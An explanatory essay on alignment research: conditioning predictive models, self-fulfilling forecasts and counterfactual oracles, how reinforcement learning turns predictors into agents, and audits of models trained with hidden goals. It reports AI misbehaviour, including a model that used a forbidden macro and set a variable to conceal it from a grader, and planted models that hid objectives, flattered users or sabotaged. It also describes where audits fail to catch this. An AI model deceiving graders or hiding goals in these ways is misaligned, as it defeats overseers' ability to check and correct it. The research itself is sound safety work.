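Another remedy is to split a large project into many small tasks that people could plausibly finish. The developers cannot feed the results into the next prompt, because a year's research appearing overnight is even less likely than the same research taking a year. More tasks also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of coming from a malign AI, the chance that at least one of 100 answers does is 63%. The risks are not independent if the model is sure whether such AIs exist and only the developers are uncertain, so taking more answers then adds little risk.

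Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues also recommend never asking for more than the model can do. Developers could try increasingly demanding prompts and stop when the answers no longer improve, since a harder prompt would then add danger without any benefit. The researchers also recognize that the basic approach is circular, because predicting the future is most dangerous when it is likely to contain misaligned AIs, which is also when people most need help. Predicting a future that is likely to contain aligned AIs is fairly safe, but people need those predictions less.

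A prompt also cannot rule out that the training data comes from a simulation. A future AI could run many simulations of the model to influence its predictions, and anything in a prompt could also appear in those simulations. The model would be safer if it assumed that its data came from a particular physical source, such as certain websites, rather than from any possible source. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues think that developers will probably need interpretability tools to confirm that a model assumes this. Those tools would examine what the model assumes about its data, not whether it searches.

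Marks and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach to the prediction of AIs. They accept that the Assistant is an AI and want to give it better examples to follow, such as stories about AIs that behave admirably. Tice and colleagues found that adding more descriptions of harmful AI behaviour to the original training text made the assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better. Good examples may improve everyday behaviour, but it is less clear that they would help with a request for superhuman work, where the model has to judge which AI could have done the work rather than which would make a good role model.

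### Self-fulfilling predictions

A model can also cause harm by predicting accurately, if people act on its predictions. Suppose a model publishes the probability that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank tomorrow. Depositors read the forecast, and a high number frightens them. Two very different forecasts can then both be accurate. If the model publishes 30%, a few people withdraw their money and the chance of a run is 30%. If it publishes 98%, far more people do so and the chance is 98%.

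They do not have the same expected loss. When an event has probability *p* and the model predicts *p*, its expected log loss is

$$L(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This gives an expected loss of 0.61 nats for the forecast of 0.3 and 0.10 nats for the forecast of 0.98 (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A predictor that chooses the accurate forecast with the lowest expected loss will therefore choose 0.98, which causes the run. The loss is lower because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict, so the predictor can make this choice without having the bank's failure as a goal.

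The predictor might not even choose an accurate forecast. Suppose that publishing 0.99 would make the chance of a run 98.5%. The forecast would be slightly too high, but its expected loss would be only

$$-0.985\ln 0.99-0.015\ln 0.01\approx 0.08$$

which is lower than for either of the accurate ones.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues worry that a strong predictor with this incentive would favour highly predictable worlds, and note that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. People may act on a forecast of disaster even when doing so helps cause it. For example, depositors who read that a bank run is almost certain are each better off withdrawing their money, even if all of them would be better off leaving it in the bank. If people reject forecasts that look bad, the predictor has an incentive to find predictable outcomes that merely look good.

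Models might handle such questions in less harmful ways. Jozdien's early tests suggested that GPT-3 predicts how people typically react to its outputs and does not search for a self-fulfilling forecast. A stronger model could also predict typical reactions, then keep only the self-fulfilling outcomes, which would still be fairly ordinary. Solving directly for a self-fulfilling forecast would be more dangerous, because the model would no longer be restricted to likely outcomes.

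A detector that looks for outputs chosen for their effects should flag a model that compares forecasts in this way. It would not help if training, rather than the model, selected forecasts for their effects. Suppose developers keep training a network on its own published forecasts and their outcomes. Whenever the network happens to publish an alarming number, the forecast tends to come true and the loss is low, so training could make alarming forecasts a habit. The trained network would publish them without comparing alternatives, like the robot that learned to sweep dirt under the carpet.

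Developers can remove the incentive by scoring only forecasts that cannot affect the outcome. A random device decides each time whether to publish the forecast or lock it away unread. The developers then use only the locked-away forecasts for training. A system trained like this is called a *counterfactual oracle*. Let *q* be the chance of a run when nobody reads a forecast. If the model gives the number *p*, its expected loss is

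$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

Here *p* cannot change *q*, so the expected loss is lowest when *p* = *q*. If *q* is 0.2, a forecast of 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.50, while a more frightening forecast of 0.98 raises it to 3.13.

Training on existing text works in a similar way, since no prediction can change that text. Jozdien argues that a model which took its own influence into account would do badly in such training. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues are less sure. Existing text gives a model no reason to consider its influence, but unlike the locked-away bank forecasts, it also contains no case in which the model's prediction would have changed the outcome if somebody had read it. Training therefore may not determine what the model does when people start to read its forecasts.

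Developers could also test for the problem. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues suggest telling a model that its users will do whatever it predicts, then asking which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. The developers then ask again, but tell the model that no one will act on its answer. If the model predicts simpler experiments only when it expects people to follow its predictions, it may be choosing a future that is easy to predict.

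The main drawback of a counterfactual oracle is that it estimates the chance of a run if nobody reads the forecast, and publishing "20%" may change that chance. Locking forecasts away also means losing some that would have been useful. If the device locks away one in 100, developers need 100,000 forecasts to get 1,000 that they can score. Locking away a larger share leaves fewer to use.

The method also does not cover every way a prediction can influence the world. Other AIs may predict what the model would have said and act on that, even when its answer is kept secret. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues therefore think the model will probably have to predict worlds without any powerful AIs, not only worlds without malign ones. This condition is stricter than the one they already found hard to guarantee. Jozdien adds that a model trained this way may do badly at predicting a future in which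 everybody uses it. Its developers also could not train it on people's reactions to its answers, because its answers caused those reactions.

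## When predictors are trained into agents

Suppose developers check a language model as soon as it has learned to predict text, and their detector finds no mesa-optimizer. They then train the model with reinforcement learning and connect it to tools. They can still rely on the earlier check only if the model has not since become an optimizer or part of one.

In *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022), Jozdien raised the possibility that predictors and optimizers are so close in the space of possible networks that reinforcement learning on a strong language model would directly produce an optimizer. Jozdien had no firm opinion on this, but added that developers could also use a predictor as one part of an agent. Very powerful predictors might solve alignment if agents trained by reinforcement learning could not compete with them. Jozdien thought this unlikely, partly because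 there was no clear line between research on predictors and research on agents, which developers have since combined.

### From predictor to agent

Leading systems still start as predictors of text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a newer stage, *mid-training*, in which developers continue training the model on 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected text, rich in mathematics, science and code. This is meant to prepare the model for reinforcement learning by instilling habits such as checking results, backtracking after mistakes and dividing problems into subgoals. The guide cites an experiment in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved Qwen models but failed on Llama models, which lacked these habits.

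Next comes reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this removes the need for human feedback. In one common method, GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. An attempt with reward *r*<sub>*i*</sub> gets the weight

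$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the task.

The attempts can include the use of tools. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes how a Qwen model with only 0.8 billion parameters learned to use a search tool while answering questions. Its share of exactly correct answers rose from 9.2% to an average of between 27.1% and 30.7%, and to 35.2% in the best run. Six of the seven test sets were not used in training. For longer tasks, developers also give agents a memory that lets them continue earlier work.

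This training removes some of the reasons for expecting a harmless predictor and weakens others:

| Reason to trust a predictor | Training on existing text | Reinforcement learning on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot influence what it has to predict | Holds, because people have already written the text | Fails, because early actions change what happens later and how much reward follows |
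| Training penalizes outputs that differ from what people would write | Holds | Fails where an unusual output earns more reward |
| Likely outcomes are more common than extreme ones | Holds, unless the prompt demands an extreme outcome | Holds only while the model stays close to the original predictor |

The last row depends on a penalty that developers can add for moving away from the original model. Let *π*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) be the probability that the original model gives to an output *x*, *R*(*x*) the reward, and *β* the strength of the penalty. With the usual penalty, the best possible policy is

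$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}}{\sum_{y}\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

In the paperclip example, the original model described someone taking over the world's steel industry once in a billion samples. Suppose this continuation earns a reward of 1 and the two ordinary ones earn 0. With *β* = 1, its probability rises only to about three in a billion. With *β* = 0.05 it is 33%, and with *β* = 0.04 it is 99%. A strong penalty therefore keeps the continuation rare, but when the penalty is already weak, a slight further reduction can make it almost certain.

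The formula gives the best policy, but training may never find it. A model that describes the takeover once in a billion attempts will probably not do so in a few million, so training will have no such description to reward. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) likewise argues that reinforcement learning under a strong penalty of this kind may only amplify what the original model could already do.

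### Does reinforcement learning add planning?

Several studies support the view that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies abilities a model already has. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews them. In one, Yue and colleagues let models attempt each problem many times. Models trained with reinforcement learning did much better on the first attempt, but the original models often caught up given enough attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 200 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 80%, its first attempt is far more likely to succeed, but its chance of solving the problem within 200 attempts hardly changes.

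Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions, *f* and *g*, but never showed them the combination *f*(*g*(*x*)). Reinforcement learning taught the models to combine the functions, and they could then use this ability in new settings. Qin and colleagues separated planning from execution in mathematics. They found that reinforcement learning mainly made models more reliable at carrying out solutions to problems they already knew how to approach, and that weak planning still limited them on less familiar problems.

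Qu argues that the answer depends on what the model can do before reinforcement learning. A model may be able to perform every step of a solution but almost never put the steps together. In tests on three small language models, some models that performed every step reliably still failed to improve, because no complete solution came up during training. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps made reinforcement learning effective. GRPO's formula suggests that the examples help by making successes common enough to learn from. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success, compared with 81% if one in ten succeeds.

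*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found the largest gains between these extremes. When pre-training had included a limited number of difficult problems, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on even longer problems by more than 22 percentage points. A problem counted as solved if any of 128 attempts succeeded. Models that had already seen many difficult problems gained less.

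Experiments on models' internals suggest that much of the change is in when a model uses its abilities. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied models before and after they learned to reason at length. They sorted the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking an intermediate result. For each kind, they found a vector that made the original model take that kind of step. The original model then wrote the answers. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the trained model's activations determined which vector to add.

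This hybrid recovered roughly 76% of the improvement on mathematics problems for models trained purely by reinforcement learning, with steering on only about 5% to 12% of tokens. It recovered 11% for models trained to imitate another model's written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning abilities it already has, while imitation adds new ones.

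*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that adding a vector from the original model's activations to the reasoning model made it go back and reconsider its work more often. Adding the same vector to the original model did not have this effect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that a single trained vector at one layer recovered a substantial part of the gain from full reinforcement learning.

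These results weaken the case for persistence, because they suggest that a small change can turn a model that could compare plans but rarely did into one that does so whenever it helps. They also suggest that developers would have less to inspect. If most of the machinery is already there before reinforcement learning, developers could examine it then and look for what changes during training. Jozdien had proposed watching a language model's internals while deliberately turning it into an agent, hoping to learn to recognize the change. Comparing before and after would work less well for imitation, which appears to install new mechanisms.

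But Venhoff's team measured success at mathematics, which does not show whether training gave a model a goal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to showing this. The experiment uses two modified copies of a language model. One describes an activation in ordinary language, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. The researchers train both to make the reconstruction accurate.

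The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but added a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the tool's descriptions of the activations at one token, and used the edited descriptions to alter the activations. The model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change.

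This resembles the test for whether a model chooses outputs for their effects, and Opus 4.6 did not respond as a pure predictor should. But the prompt stated the reward openly, so the model may have been predicting what an assistant with that reward would write. The researchers also describe its behaviour on this prompt as brittle.

### A search made of three predictions

A system can search even if reinforcement learning has changed nothing in its model. Suppose a hospital uses a pure predictor to find a way to shorten its waiting list, and calls the model three times:

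1. The proposer's prompt asks for ten plans.
2. The scorer's prompt describes each plan and asks how many people will be on the list in six months.
3. The selector's prompt gives the plans with their predicted numbers and asks for the plan with the lowest one.

In the three calls, the model lists ideas, estimates numbers and finds the smallest number in a list. A very strict detector might flag the third call, but it would then have to flag any model that can sort a list. Together, the calls count as an optimizer because they generate candidate plans, evaluate their consequences and choose one.

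The loop can also undo the predictor's tendency toward ordinary outcomes. Suppose 1% of the proposed plans would remove every patient who fails to answer a letter, and that this gives the shortest list. If the hospital asks for a single plan, it has a 1% chance of getting one of these. If it picks the plan with the shortest list from ten independent proposals, the chance is about 10%. With 100 proposals it is 63%, and with 500 it is more than 99%. The model's weights are the same in every case, so inspecting them cannot show how hard the system optimizes.

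The goal of this loop is easy to read because it is written in the scorer's prompt. The hospital could instead ask how many patients each plan would treat, which would give the search a better target without changing the network. But the model can also contribute to the goal. Suppose it underestimates the waiting list by 300 people whenever a plan includes buying more AI software. If an ordinary plan would leave 6,900 people waiting and a plan with the software would leave 7,000, the loop chooses the plan with the software. A detector would miss this bias because it involves no search, but within the loop it works as part of the objective.

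Agents trained to reason can write down options, judge them and pick one in one continuous text, while each pass through the network adds only one token. Developers can read this text, but it may leave out important parts of the reasoning. In one case from testing before its release, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and set a variable to indicate that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their tool's descriptions of the model's activations referred to misleading a grader, but the model's written output contained none of this reasoning.

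To find out whether such a system searches, developers therefore have to examine the network, the text it writes and the program that connects calls to the network, though they could often get the same answer by watching the system work.

### What a positive result is worth

An agent that tries to repair a program, runs the tests, sees them fail and tries another repair is plainly pursuing something. Let *p* be the probability developers give to its being an optimizer before they run a detector. Even a perfect yes-or-no detector removes, on average, only

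$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of uncertainty. At *p* = 0.5 this is 1 bit, but at *p* = 0.99 it is 0.08. A positive result also leaves the relative odds of a good and a bad goal where they were.

In the forbidden macro case, a detector that found an optimizer would not have revealed any thoughts of misleading a grader. It would have given the same result for a model working just as persistently within the rules.

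A detector that showed where the search takes place would narrow down where to look for the goal, though it wouldn't identify the goal. If only the loop around the network searches, developers can find much of the goal in prompts and code, where they can change it. If the network itself chooses outputs by their effects, part of the goal may be hidden in its activations.

One might also object that an agent can appear to pursue a goal without having one. A 2026 study introduced on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* examines whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. If a reliable detector unexpectedly found no mesa-optimizer, that would suggest the second kind of failure, and developers could look for unstable habits instead of a hidden plan. But this result should be rare for a capable agent that completes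 long tasks.

Even strong evidence from a model's internals that it has a bad goal may not lead to action. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that such evidence is unlikely to convince enough people to withdraw the model, unless it leads to examples of bad behaviour that people can understand. The evidence could still help staff find an input that triggers such behaviour, tighten their safeguards, or test ways to remove the problem. It might also lead a company to act on a commitment it had made in advance.

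These benefits come from detecting misalignment, which is a more specific finding than detecting an optimizer.

### Audits of planted goals

Researchers test how well people can identify a model's goal by training a goal into a model and asking others to find it. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a model that had learned to do whatever it believed a *reward model* would score highly. A reward model is a program that rates an AI's answers during training. The researchers trained their model on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in reward models. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide why it did so.

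Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong, and three found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). But auditors in this and similar experiments had an important advantage in their access to training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes on this model depended crucially on having that data, which contained the fictional study.

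*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that AI agents took over the auditors' role later in 2025 and also uncovered the planted goal. One of their tools broke the model's activations into features. The agents succeeded when researchers had trained this tool on data that included the fictional study, but failed when the data left the study out. So the tool may have worked partly as a way to search the training data.

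The newer tool that describes activations in words reduced this dependence, but auditing agents that used it still usually failed. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without the model's training data, agents with the tool found the motivation between 12% and 15% of the time. Without the tool, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

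The result also depended on which layer researchers examined. At a layer near the middle of the network, the descriptions sometimes mentioned reward-model biases or even named the Oxford study. A version trained at a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them. A developer who used only that version would have learned that the model tended to put chocolate in recipes, but not why.

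AuditBench tests a wider range of behaviours. It has 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a wish to make users emotionally attached. Further training taught the models not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

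With an ordinary chat interface, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue and did not examine the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that did examine internals helped mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. On these models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest models, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and received the stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

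*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes another audit, which used the checks Anthropic normally runs before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they did. The audit also covered too few models to give a good estimate of error rates. An audit that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both of the harmless ones here a quarter of the time.

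| Audit | What the auditors had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, 2025 | Auditing tools | Three of four human teams succeeded |
| Same objective, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Descriptions of activations, but no training data | 12% to 15% of AI investigations succeeded |
| AuditBench | Chat only | 35.5% succeeded |
| AuditBench | Chat and the best tool | 58.0% succeeded |
| Treutlein and colleagues | A person with an auditing agent | Found three of three overt saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model |

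The rates are not directly comparable, because the models, auditors and definitions of success differed.

### From a planted goal to an unknown one

Most of AuditBench's behaviours are closer to habits than to goals. An auditor who discovers that a model flatters everyone has described what it does, but has not shown that flattery is its goal. The hidden objective from 2025 is a better test of whether auditors can find goals, since they have to find the reason behind dozens of odd behaviours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tool helped with this step, but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that auditors discovered.

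Planting a goal may also make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a network, whereas a goal that developed during ordinary training might be more spread out. The training method made a large difference in their own results. Averaged over all tools, auditors succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group of models but only 22.2% of the hardest, and nobody knows which group future systems will resemble.

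In a planted-goal test, researchers also know when the auditor is right. An AuditBench auditor can make ten guesses and succeed with only one right, because a grader compares them all with the known answer. Developers auditing a new model would have no known answer, so they would have to test each guess, and all ten might be wrong.

Tools that read activations can also raise false suspicions. In one case, the tool's output described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it did not. Researchers can check claims like this against the text, but they cannot directly check a claim about a model's hidden goals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore pay more attention to general themes than to details, and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several tokens. They tested these rules on claims about texts, so nobody knows whether the rules work as well for claims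 about goals.

Auditors can miss the answer because of a wrong assumption, even when they have the necessary evidence. Auditing agents that could search only the part of the 2025 model's training data containing the fictional study did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents with all the data tended to assume that the problem came from the later stages of training, so they spent most of their time searching there. In AuditBench, auditors saw evidence that a model was cheating on programming tests but asked it general questions about programming instead of looking for the cheating.

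A developer who suspects from an unknown model's activations that it has a particular goal could test whether that goal predicts its behaviour under different conditions. But if the model behaves well until a rare opportunity appears, the developer still has to know which opportunity to create.

### The price of keeping a predictor

Detection remains useful if developers keep some models as pure predictors. In those models, a search that selects outputs by their effects would be unexpected, so finding one would be a reason to stop. Developers could save a copy of a model before reinforcement learning and use it to forecast the results of an agent's plans. As long as they do not change the copy's weights, later training of the agent cannot turn the copy into an optimizer. They may need to save the copy before mid-training, since developers use that stage to strengthen habits that help a model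 plan.

Forgoing reinforcement learning means giving up the performance it would have added. In the experiment with the small search agent, the model answered about 30% of questions correctly with reinforcement learning and about 9% without it. Jozdien expected that making a predictor safe would have further drawbacks. Checking its internals throughout training would slow the work down, especially if the required property was hard to maintain. Changing its data to make dangerous predictions less likely could make it worse at some tasks. Jozdien called this assessment tentative because the drawbacks depended on solutions that did not yet exist.

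Developers can recover some of the lost ability by sampling the predictor more times on each problem. If a predictor solves a problem in 2% of attempts, it needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. A trained model with an 80% success rate needs two. The extra attempts help only if something can pick out the correct answer. A system that generates 149 candidates and selects the best is again performing a search.

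A program can check each candidate proof in mathematics, so the developers know exactly what the search selects for, but no such program exists for the hospital's waiting list. Staff could read all 149 plans, which would take time, or let the model choose, which would recreate the three-call optimizer.
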